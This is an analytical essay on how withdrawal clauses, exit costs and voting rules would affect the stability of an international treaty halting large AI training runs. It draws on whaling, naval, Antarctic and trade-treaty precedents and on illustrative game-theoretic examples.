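Drafters need to distinguish between parties that leave because another party left and parties that leave for the same reason, because the two call for different clauses. If one party's withdrawal makes others consider leaving, the remaining parties can try to reassure them. But if a new training method made the treaty's limit on training useless, several governments might leave within weeks, and reassurance wouldn't help. The treaty would need a quick way to revise the limit.

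### Why a halt may be more fragile

Under most treaties, a state gains only a little more by leaving while the others stay bound. Under a halt, it could gain much more. If it resumed training alone, no remaining party could lawfully compete with it, and any lead it gained could grow for as long as the others complied.

The other parties would also lose more by staying once a rival had resumed. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States left a halt and returned to its earlier pace, and China waited a year to resume, China's lag would grow to about nineteen months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. By comparison, the United States took many years to deploy 44 interceptors, which gave Russia plenty of time to decide on a response.

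MIRI expects the remaining states to sabotage a project that breaks the halt, but admits that they might join the race instead. They are most likely to join if they have their own hardware and doubt that anyone can stop the project. Both conditions would probably hold if the United States or China left with its chips. The duty to hand over hardware is therefore as important for keeping the other parties in the treaty as for slowing the state that leaves.

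These pressures can change a government's decision, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose leaving would cost a government 40 in sanctions and lost trade. Resuming AI development is worth 30 if it would be the only state to do so, but only 10 once another has resumed. It also loses 15 by staying bound for each state that has already left and resumed. If nobody has left, the benefit of leaving is 30, which is less than the cost, so the government stays. The benefit is 10 + 15 = 25 after one departure and 10 + 30 = 40 after two, still no more than the cost. After a third, it is 10 + 45 = 55, and the government leaves.

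This calculation assumes that the government thinks it could win the race. If it believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone no matter who built it, joining the race would not make it safer, and it would do better to help stop the state that had left. A halt among governments that firmly believe this could be more stable than an ordinary arms treaty. But governments may sign for other reasons, such as fear of unemployment or of a rival, and their beliefs may weaken after years without a disaster.

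### How one exit can become four

A government's threshold is the number of departures that would make it leave, which was three in the example above. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used thresholds in 1978 to explain how two almost identical crowds could behave very differently, and the same arithmetic applies to a treaty.

Suppose a halt has five parties. A will leave even if nobody else has. B will leave once one other party has left, C once two have, D once three have, and E only once five have.

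| Party | Threshold | Result | Result if B's threshold is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Leaves first | Leaves |
| B | 1 | Leaves second | Stays |
| C | 2 | Leaves third | Stays |
| D | 3 | Leaves fourth | Stays |
| E | 5 | Stays | Stays |

A's departure leads B to leave, C follows once A and B have left, and D follows once all three have. E stays because it would leave only after more than four departures, and there are only four other parties. If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2, A still leaves but no other party follows, because B and C would each leave only after a second departure. Four parties then remain instead of one.

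A small change in one government's attitude therefore keeps three parties in the treaty. The same effort spent elsewhere may keep far fewer. If the other parties raised D's threshold from 3 to 4, perhaps through heavier sanctions, A, B and C would still leave and only D would stay. But nobody can observe these thresholds. Governments have reasons to hide them, and may not know their own until a rival gives notice. The most nervous party is probably the one closest in ability to the departing state, since it has the most to lose by waiting.

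Counting each party equally also understates the effect of a great power's exit. Suppose the others treat A's departure as equal to three ordinary ones. A's exit alone then meets the thresholds of B, C and D, even if B's is raised to 2, which stopped the chain when A was an ordinary member. Once those three leave, the count is six, above E's threshold of 5, so E leaves too.

The length of the notice period affects how quickly parties follow one another out of the treaty. If every party must give twelve months' notice and each waits until the previous one has left before giving it, D leaves four years after A's notice, and the remaining parties would have time to intervene at every step. If governments react to notices instead of departures, B, C and D could each give notice the day after the previous party, and all four would leave within three days of one another. The withdrawals from the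 landmine treaty were closer to the fast case, and those from the Open Skies Treaty were closer to the slow one.

### Clauses for the remaining parties

Without a special clause, the law gives the remaining parties few options besides staying or leaving. A lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does not let them suspend the treaty. They might invoke Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks its conditions would probably be satisfied if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties had. A great power that had left would be such a state. But Article 62 covers only unforeseen changes, and parties that write a withdrawal clause have foreseen that someone might use it. Drafters can avoid a dispute over Article 62 by writing the remaining parties' options into the treaty.

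The mildest option is to require the parties to meet during the notice period. The Open Skies Treaty required a conference of all the parties between 30 and 60 days after any notice of withdrawal, to consider the effect on the treaty. The parties met on 6 July 2020, 45 days after the American notice. The United States still left, and the meeting did not resolve the problem that later led Russia to withdraw.

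A meeting under a halt treaty could do more if the departing state had no vote and the others had specific decisions to make. They could approve extra inspections and agree who would replace the departing state's chips or technical staff. They could also exchange conditional promises. State B might promise to stay if States C and D did, and if C and D made similar promises, none of the three would need to leave as a precaution.

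A meeting could also hasten the treaty's collapse. A government that thought it alone had doubts might discover that three others shared them, and the four could plan their exits together. If the parties promised publicly to stay, the departing state could see which of them was closest to leaving and press that one. The departing state might also use the meeting to announce demands, as North Korea used its first notice of withdrawal from the NPT to obtain talks. The parties should still meet within 30 days, but they should give their promises privately to the treaty's technical body, which would publish only whether enough of them had agreed to stay.

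Another option is to let the remaining parties suspend a limit only as far as the departing state exceeds it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had a clause of this kind. If a country outside the treaty's limits built warships that threatened a party's security, that party could build more itself after notifying the others, who could then increase their own fleets in proportion. In 1938, after Japan refused to accept the limits of a 1936 naval treaty, Britain, France and the United States used similar provisions in that treaty to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

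A right to match what a departing state does gives a nervous government less reason to leave early, which keeps it inside the treaty, with inspectors and registers still in place. It also makes leaving first less rewarding, because the departing state can no longer expect its rivals to hold back. In the threshold example, such a right might be just enough to raise B's threshold from 1 to 2.

But the comparison with battleships fails in one important respect, because a halt exists to prevent a kind of system that may be dangerous whoever builds it. Suppose each large training run carried an independent 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If three remaining parties each matched the departing state's one run, the total risk would rise from 5 per cent to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent. Matching also depends on knowing what the other side has done. Japan refused to disclose the size of its new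 battleships in 1938, so the other navies had to guess. A state that has left a halt may no longer admit inspectors, and its rivals would have good reason to guess high.

A safer version would let the remaining parties match the departing state's preparations but not its training runs. Once the technical panel reported that the departing state had kept its clusters, they could assemble chips, finish data centres and strengthen their defences against cyberattack. This would shorten their breakout time without immediately adding another dangerous training run. But it would also put several governments within weeks of building a banned system, so an error or a false alarm could start the race.

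Drafters could also set a minimum membership below which the treaty lapses. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty among several states does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless the text provides otherwise. The Genocide Convention, for example, would end if withdrawals left it with fewer than sixteen parties. A similar rule in a treaty to halt AI development would assure cautious governments that they could not end up bound almost alone while the major powers trained models freely, so they could wait longer before leaving.

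The same rule would make the treaty easier to destroy. If the five-party halt in the example lapsed whenever fewer than three parties remained, the departure of A, B and C would end it for both D and E, although E would otherwise have stayed. A party whose exit would bring membership below the minimum could also demand concessions from everyone else. The number of members is also a poor measure of whether a halt can still work, because it could survive the loss of thirty states without large data centres but fail after losing one great power.

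The minimum could instead depend on the share of the world's AI chips under inspection. If that share fell below, say, two-thirds, the parties would have 90 days to end the treaty by majority vote. Otherwise, it would stay in force. If they ended it, the duties to register chips and admit inspectors could continue for another year so that governments could still see what the others were doing.

The MIRI draft also needs a minimum number of members for its Executive Council. If the United States or China left while they were still the only members, the other would form a consensus by itself and could raise or abolish the training limit for every remaining party. The treaty could suspend the power to relax the limit until other parties had filled the empty seat.

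Lastly, stronger states could offer security guarantees to governments that stay. A small country might fear that a departing neighbour would use advanced AI for cyberattacks or military pressure. Its allies could promise to defend it, share intelligence about the neighbour's projects and help protect its power grid and communications. If staying became less dangerous, the country's threshold for leaving would rise.

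Such promises have a mixed record. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine assurances about its security and borders when it joined the NPT and gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The five states that left the landmine ban still wanted mines even though they all belonged to NATO, whose members promise to defend one another. Under a halt, the guarantor might be the state that leaves. If the United States left, allies such as Japan and Britain would rely for protection on the country that had abandoned the halt.

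A guarantee could also lead the guarantor to leave the treaty. As the departing state's systems improved, an ally that had promised to defend others might conclude that it could keep its promise only by training its own systems. To reduce this risk, the guarantee should specify the help allies can give without exceeding the limit, such as trained staff, secure equipment and conventional forces. It should also state that the promise gives nobody a right to resume training. This wording would not stop a frightened guarantor from leaving, but it would keep the promise from serving as grounds for withdrawal.

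## Judging whether easy exit makes the rule for lifting the halt irrelevant

When members of a halt can leave easily, a vote to keep it seems to bind only the states that would have stayed anyway, because a government that badly wants to resume training will leave. If this is right, negotiators who spend months on majorities and vetoes are wasting their time and should work only on how hard it is to leave.

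The rule for lifting the halt can still matter when exit is easy, because governments stay for different reasons. One may stay because it likes the halt. Another may want the halt lifted for everyone but think that leaving on its own would be worse than staying, perhaps because its rivals would follow. The vote on lifting the halt makes no difference to what the first government does, but the second will resume training if the vote passes and hold back if it fails. The lifting rule is irrelevant only if every state that wants the halt lifted would also be willing to leave on its own.

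### The vote on commercial whaling

The closest precedent is the moratorium on commercial whaling. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) created the International Whaling Commission, in which each party has one vote. The Commission keeps its catch limits in a Schedule attached to the treaty and can change them only with three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 it adopted the moratorium, which took effect in 1986. Lifting the ban takes the same majority, so a little over a quarter of the voting members can keep it in place indefinitely.

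The whaling treaty also gives governments several ways to avoid being bound by a vote. Under Article V, a government that objects to a change in the Schedule within a set period, at first 90 days, is not bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts commercially. Article VIII lets each party license its own nationals to kill whales for research. Article XI lets a party leave on 30 June of any year, without giving a reason, if it gives notice by 1 January. Canada left this way on 30 June 1982, according to Arctic Portal.

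Iceland combined two of these routes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) recounts that Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in time, so it left in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with an objection and resumed whaling in 2006. If a treaty to halt AI development allowed this, an outvoted government could leave, return with an exemption from the training limit and recover its vote. The treaty should therefore forbid exemptions from the limit, including for states that rejoin.

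Japan objected to the moratorium but later withdrew its objection and so became bound. It then hunted under research permits while trying to change the rules as a member. The other members turned down its requests for a small coastal hunt in 2005, 2006, 2012 and 2014. In September 2018, at a meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, it proposed a committee to recommend catch limits for healthy whale populations. It also wanted a simple majority to be enough for future changes to the Schedule.

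The proposal combined a Schedule change with a resolution that needed only a simple majority. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018* (2018) explains that Japan made the resolution conditional on the Schedule change, so the members had to accept or reject both together. They rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions. Excluding abstentions, Japan needed 51 of the 68 votes and fell 24 short.

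Japan would also have lost under a simple majority, so the high threshold did not decide the result. When the meeting opened, sixteen members had no vote because they had not paid their contributions. If all sixteen had voted with Japan, it would have had 43 of 84 votes, a bare majority but far below the 63 it needed. The three-quarters rule did not block every change, since members at the same meeting voted 58 to 7 to make the quotas for indigenous hunters more flexible.

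After the defeat, Japan's vice-minister for fisheries, Masaaki Taniai, spoke of a "fundamental reassessment" of the country's place in the Commission. Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December, six days before the deadline, and it took effect on 30 June 2019.

### What Japan gained and gave up by leaving

From July 2019 Japan could hunt whales commercially in its territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, the waters in which it controls fishing. It no longer had to present its hunts as research, a claim that had failed in 2014, when the International Court of Justice ruled that the aims of its Antarctic programme did not justify killing so many whales. Japan began with minke, Bryde's and sei whales, according to the Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). Documents listed on the Japanese Fisheries Agency's *Whaling Affairs* show that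 Japan calculated catch limits for fin whales in 2024.

In return, Japan gave up its vote and ended its research hunts in the Antarctic and the North Pacific. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) confirmed that the country would stop taking whales in the Antarctic Ocean and the Southern Hemisphere. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018) reported that Japan's annual quota there had been 333 minke whales.

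The outcome resembled a bargain that the members had failed to negotiate. In talks that ended in 2010, Japan agreed to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 over ten years, but opponents wanted a date for ending the hunt altogether, which Japan said was a main obstacle to agreement. By leaving, Japan got its coastal hunt, and its opponents got an end to Antarctic whaling. The Australian Government's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018) nevertheless called the decision extremely disappointing.

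It is hard to say how much Japan sacrificed by leaving the Commission. Experts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC* thought leaving would save the money Japan spent on Antarctic whaling, and doubted that commercial whaling would be profitable. A Japanese campaign group, the Iruka & Kujira (Dolphin & Whale) Action Network (2018), rejected the official explanation that the Commission no longer worked and pointed to costs and other problems of the government's own making. If the Antarctic hunt had become a burden, Japan lost little by giving it up.

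The strong claim is half right about Japan. Japan openly wanted to end the whaling moratorium and could have left on any 30 June, yet the voting rule restrained it for about three decades. The research permits made staying easier. Japan left when it had little hope of ending the moratorium. At the meeting that rejected its proposal, members also voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium and called lethal research unnecessary.

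The moratorium's deadline for reconsideration did not help Japan. The Commission's own rules required it to consider modifying the ban "by 1990 at the latest", and the Ministry complained that it had failed to do so. The Commission accepted a scientific method for setting safe catch limits in 1994, but talks on the accompanying inspections reached an impasse in 2007. Japan now uses that method outside the treaty. The parties to an AI halt could likewise agree on how to test whether a system is safe and still refuse to lift the halt, so a lifting rule needs to specify what happens if a review produces no decision.

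Japan's departure did not make other countries hunt more whales to keep up. Norway and Iceland were already whaling under their objections, and Japan's hunt in its own waters took nothing from them. A state that left an AI halt could start a race. This makes its departure more harmful to the others, but the prospect of a race may also discourage it from leaving.

### Leaving because a majority cannot get its way

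The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty ties the right to leave to the rule for lifting its mining ban. Article 7 bans all mining activity in Antarctica except scientific research. The ban has no end date, but it becomes easier to change in 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect. Until then, any change needs the agreement of every consultative party, meaning every state with a vote on Antarctic affairs.

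From 2048, any consultative party can call a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties that includes three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. Any amendment that lifts the mining ban must replace it with binding rules for mining. The amendment then takes effect only if three-quarters of the consultative parties ratify it, including every one of those from 1991, so any single state from the 1991 group can block it.

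Article 25 lets parties leave when a few governments hold up an amendment that the majority has adopted. If the amendment has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. Losing the vote at the conference does not give a state this right. No state can use the clause before 2048, so nobody knows how well it works.

A halt could copy this design if its Executive Council had more than two members. Suppose four of five members voted to raise the training limit and the fifth vetoed it. If the four could leave six months later, the fifth would know its veto might preserve the halt only briefly, so it would have a reason to offer a smaller increase. The clause would not help a Council of only the United States and China, because neither would have a majority if they disagreed.

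### How the right to leave affects arguments inside a treaty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how people respond when a firm or organization gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and trying to change the organization from within "voice". Easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about a problem leave first. Japan's departure weakened the voice of whaling's supporters in this way. They lost their most determined advocate and, on the 2018 figures, would now have 26 votes out of 67.

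A believable threat to leave can also strengthen voice. Helfer applies Hirschman's idea to treaties, citing the United States' withdrawal from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s. The organizations lost American support and money, and the United States rejoined after they had changed.

The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization, is a closer precedent for how withdrawal could undermine a halt. The United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new one. Developing countries had to accept the whole new package or stay in a treaty that the Americans and Europeans had left. A leading AI power that could not win a vote to lift the halt might likewise leave with its allies and open a new treaty with a much higher training limit,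 while claiming that it still supported restraint.

A threat to leave works only if the other members would rather grant the demand than see the state go. Japan's threat won no concession, probably because its opponents lost little when it left and even gained an end to its Antarctic hunt.

Daßler and colleagues modeled how voting and exit rules work together. They divide an organization into a core that controls the votes and a weak group that does not. The core proposes a change that benefits itself and harms the weak group by the same amount. The weak group then accepts the change, vetoes it if the rules allow, or leaves. Since the core can predict this response, it asks for as much as the weak group will tolerate.

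Suppose the weak group starts with a benefit of 10 from membership and would lose 6 by leaving without a legal right to do so. The table shows the outcome for the group.

| Gain from leaving while the others stay bound | No veto and no exit right | Free exit right | Veto but no exit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 | 10 |
| 12 | 6 | Leaves with 12 | 10 |

In the top row, the core can take 16 from a group with no protection, because the group will accept anything slightly better than a loss of 6. If the group can leave freely, the core can take only 10, so the right to leave gives the weak group a voice even if it stays. In the bottom row, leaving freely is worth 12 and membership at most 10, so the weak group leaves even if the core asks for nothing. It would stay if leaving were worth 6 less. A halt could easily be like the bottom row, since the advantage of training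 AI while others have stopped may be very large.

The model covers changes that a majority imposes, but a state that wants to end a halt wants a change itself. A veto lets that state block a tighter limit but does not help it lift the existing one.

The same researchers compared 264 international organizations. Exit clauses appeared in 41 per cent of the 94 that decided by unanimity, 57 per cent of the 122 with majority voting, and 77 per cent of the 48 that gave some members more votes than others. The researchers do not claim that the voting rule caused the difference, but the pattern fits their idea that states want a right to leave when they cannot block decisions. Most parties to the MIRI draft would be unable to block decisions, since the consensus rule protects only members of the Council.

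### When only unanimity can enforce itself

Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli asked in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006) which voting rules can last if nobody can force a state to obey the result. Their model is a repeated game, in which the same states face a similar choice again and again. In each round, every state learns whether a proposed joint action would help or hurt it, votes, and then decides whether to comply with the result. If any state defies the result, cooperation breaks down and all of them lose the benefits of later rounds.

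An invented example with three states illustrates their reasoning. In each round, each state has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 6 if the group acts, independently of the others. If two states gain and one loses, the total is 10 + 10 − 6 = 14, so the group should act. If only one gains, the total is 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, so it should not. Majority rule therefore gives the best result for the group.

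Under majority rule, all three states favour the action in one round out of eight. A given state is on the winning side of a two-to-one vote in favour in a quarter of rounds, and on the losing side of such a vote in an eighth. Its average gain per round is

(1/8 × 10) + (1/4 × 10) − (1/8 × 6) = 3.

Under unanimity, the states act only when all three agree, and the average gain falls to 1/8 × 10 = 1.25.

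Now suppose a state has just lost a vote. By refusing to take part, it saves 6 today but gives up an average of 3 in every later round. If it counts each round as worth 90 per cent of the one before, those later rounds are worth 3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 27, so it obeys. If it counts each round as worth only half of the one before, they are worth 3 × (0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + …) = 3, so it refuses. It breaks even if it counts each round as worth two-thirds of the one before. Below that level majority rule collapses, but unanimity survives, because no state ever has to do something that harms it.

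In a larger group, a three-quarters rule would not solve the problem. An outvoted state would still save 6 by refusing, and later rounds would be worth less to it because the group would miss more good opportunities. If majority rule is best for the group but states care too little about the future to obey it, the only rule left is unanimity.

This counts against the consensus rule in the MIRI draft. In Maggi and Morelli's model, states need unanimity to act together, and without it each does what it likes. The joint action in a halt is restraint, and without an agreement every state may train. Their unanimity rule would therefore require every state to agree to continue the halt, much as Finke proposes for the end of his five-year term. The MIRI draft instead requires consensus to relax the limit, so one member of the Council can keep it in place when all the others want to relax it. Such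 a rule needs exit to be difficult or states to greatly value future cooperation.

The example also assumes that each state wins some votes and loses others. A state that the action always harmed would lose an average of 1.5 a round under majority rule (1/4 × 6), because the other two would both favour the action in a quarter of rounds. That state would not obey, however much it valued later rounds. Japan was in much the same position after repeatedly losing the same argument. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might not care about later rounds, and so might not obey either.

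### Comparing leaving with voting

Another invented example compares what a state can get by leaving with what it can get from a vote. Let staying in the halt be worth 0. Resuming alone is worth 10, resuming while others follow is worth 2, and leaving costs 5. If the chance that others follow is p, the net gain from leaving is

10 × (1 − p) + 2 × p − 5 = 5 − 8p.

This is positive only if p is below 0.625. If the state thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that others will follow, leaving is worth 5 − 6.4 = −1.4, so it stays even though it would like the halt to end.

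A successful vote to lift the halt is worth 2 to the state, because everyone could resume without an exit cost. Leaving is better only if 5 − 8p is greater than 2, which means p is below 0.375.

| Chance that others follow | What the state does after losing a vote | Whether lifting the halt for everyone would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.625 | Stays | Yes |
| Between 0.375 and 0.625 | Leaves, or threatens to | Yes |
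| Below 0.375 | Leaves | No, because it would rather train alone |

The strong claim is correct in the bottom row, where the state has no use for a vote because it wants the lead it would gain by being the only one training. In the top row, the vote has its full effect. In the middle row, a state can bargain by threatening to leave, and so win a relaxation that the members would otherwise refuse.

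Suppose p is 0.5, so leaving is worth 1 to the state. A rival would lose 3 if the halt ended for everyone, so it votes against lifting. If the state leaves, the rival loses 4 if it manages to follow and 8 if it cannot, perhaps because its chips are in storage or its legislature refuses. Its average loss is therefore 6. If the state's threat to leave is believable, the rival would rather change its vote and lose 3.

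The rival can keep the state in the treaty by conceding only part of the relaxation, because the state will stay for any relaxation worth more than 1 to it, which is half the value of ending the halt. If gains and losses are proportional to the size of the change, slightly more than half of the full relaxation would be enough, and the rival would lose only a little more than 1.5. Finke imagines lifting a halt through a series of gradual increases, which would leave more room for compromise than Japan's all-or-nothing package did.

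An exit cost above 6 removes the state's threat to leave. With p still at 0.5, resuming is worth an average of 6 before subtracting that cost, so if leaving cost 7 instead of 5, the state would lose an average of 1 by going. The rival could then vote against lifting the halt and keep it unchanged.

| Exit cost | The state leaves if p is below | It prefers leaving even to a successful vote if p is below |
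|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.25 | Never |
| 10 | Never | Never |

A high exit cost makes the vote binding again, even when the result is bad. If the state would gain 2 from lifting the halt and the rival would lose only 1, the two together would be better off lifting it, but the rival could still refuse and the state could do nothing about it.

In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), the legal scholar Timothy Meyer argues that exit costs affect who can force a treaty's members to renegotiate. High exit costs make it harder for a state that expects to gain power to demand better terms later by threatening to leave, and they protect the terms that a state expecting to decline can get today. Under a halt, a government that was building up its own chip industry would want the penalty for leaving to shrink over time. It might ask for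 something at the start, such as a larger share of the permitted chips, in return for accepting a lasting penalty.

### Three kinds of state under the MIRI draft

A state's position in AI affects both how it would vote and whether it would leave. In the next table, the exit cost is still 5 and the value of staying is still 0, but the gain from resuming varies by kind of state.

| State | Resuming alone | Resuming with others | Leaves if p is below | Vote on lifting the halt |
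|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI power | 10 | 2 | 0.625 | For |
| Chips but no lead | 7 | −1 | 0.25 | Against |
| Neither chips nor a lead | 1 | −1 | Never | Against |

**A leading AI power** can make the strongest threat to leave. China could veto a higher limit that the United States wanted, but an American threat to leave could still put pressure on China. Some of that pressure would be financial, because Article III makes the Council's members pay the treaty's regular budget. If either the United States or China left, the other would have to finance all the inspectors or find new contributors. The draft could weaken this threat by requiring each Council member to pay several years' contributions in advance.

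The threat fails if the leading power believes that its rival would follow at once. China could strengthen that belief by staying ready to restart, but the United States would then trust it less. A treaty right to match a departing state's preparations would be a better way to raise p. The duty to surrender hardware instead raises the exit cost. If that cost rose from 5 to 9, the leading power would leave only if p were below 0.125.

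**A state with chips but no lead** may vote to keep the halt and still be tempted to leave it. In the example, ending the halt for everyone would make this state worse off by 1, because the leading power would regain its advantage. Leaving by itself would make it better off by 2 if nobody followed. China might fit this description, given the estimate that American models are about seven months ahead. With a seat on the Council, it could veto any relaxation of the halt. It would probably not leave, because the United States would have the means and a strong reason to follow.

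A country with many chips but no seat on the Council could not block a relaxation of the halt. Its threat to leave would matter mainly if its departure might lead a great power to leave too. The two Council members might then offer it a seat or extra security to keep it in the treaty.

**A state with neither chips nor a lead** gains nothing by leaving to train, whatever the others do. The rule for lifting the halt matters greatly to it because other governments' decisions determine the risk it faces, yet the MIRI draft gives it no vote. The Council may invite selected parties to join its debates and may share sensitive information with them, so such a state could at least take part in the discussion. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as incentives to join. A state that left would risk losing both.

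Some countries in this group have other sources of power, as the Netherlands does through the chip-equipment maker ASML. Scher and colleagues expect the Council may add states with "specific leverage over AI development". Such a state should ask for a seat before the treaty is signed, because its bargaining power is greatest while the founders still need its cooperation.

### What the lifting rule still does when leaving is easy

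Even when exit is easy, a vote lets states resume development together. If two states like the leading power in the example both left, each would gain 2 and lose 5, for a combined loss of 6. If they lifted the halt by agreement, they would have a combined gain of 4. They would also keep their inspectors and start on the same day, and they could agree on a new limit instead of having none. A state that expects others to follow it out therefore has good reason to seek their votes before leaving.

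The lifting rule also makes clear which training runs are lawful. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. If the Council has raised the limit above that figure, the run is an ordinary commercial project. Otherwise, Article II of the MIRI draft treats the run as an attempt to create superintelligence unless the technical body has authorized it. That presumption could help other governments justify sanctions or even force.

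A successful vote would also remove the risk of Protective Actions for any run below the new limit, whereas a state that withdraws still faces that risk. It would also reassure chip suppliers, investors and allies, who might hesitate to work with a state that had left.

The lifting rule also affects how often states want to leave, because each refusal of a request for a higher limit gives a government another occasion to consider leaving. Suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance of wanting a higher limit each year, independent of other years. If the members agree to half of its requests, it has a 10 per cent chance of a refusal in any year, and the chance of at least one refusal in ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. That chance rises to about 86 per cent if they agree to only one request in ten, and falls to about 18 per cent if they agree to nine in ten.

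A rule that grants nearly every request would keep members in the treaty but would hardly halt development. Members need a way to tell a justified request from a dangerous one, but Finke surveyed several major arms control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The parties to a halt could agree in advance on safety tests for each small increase in the limit, and require any member that blocks an increase after the tests are passed to publish its reasons. An outvoted government would then know what it had to show to win the next vote. Japan never knew this in its thirty years under the whaling moratorium.
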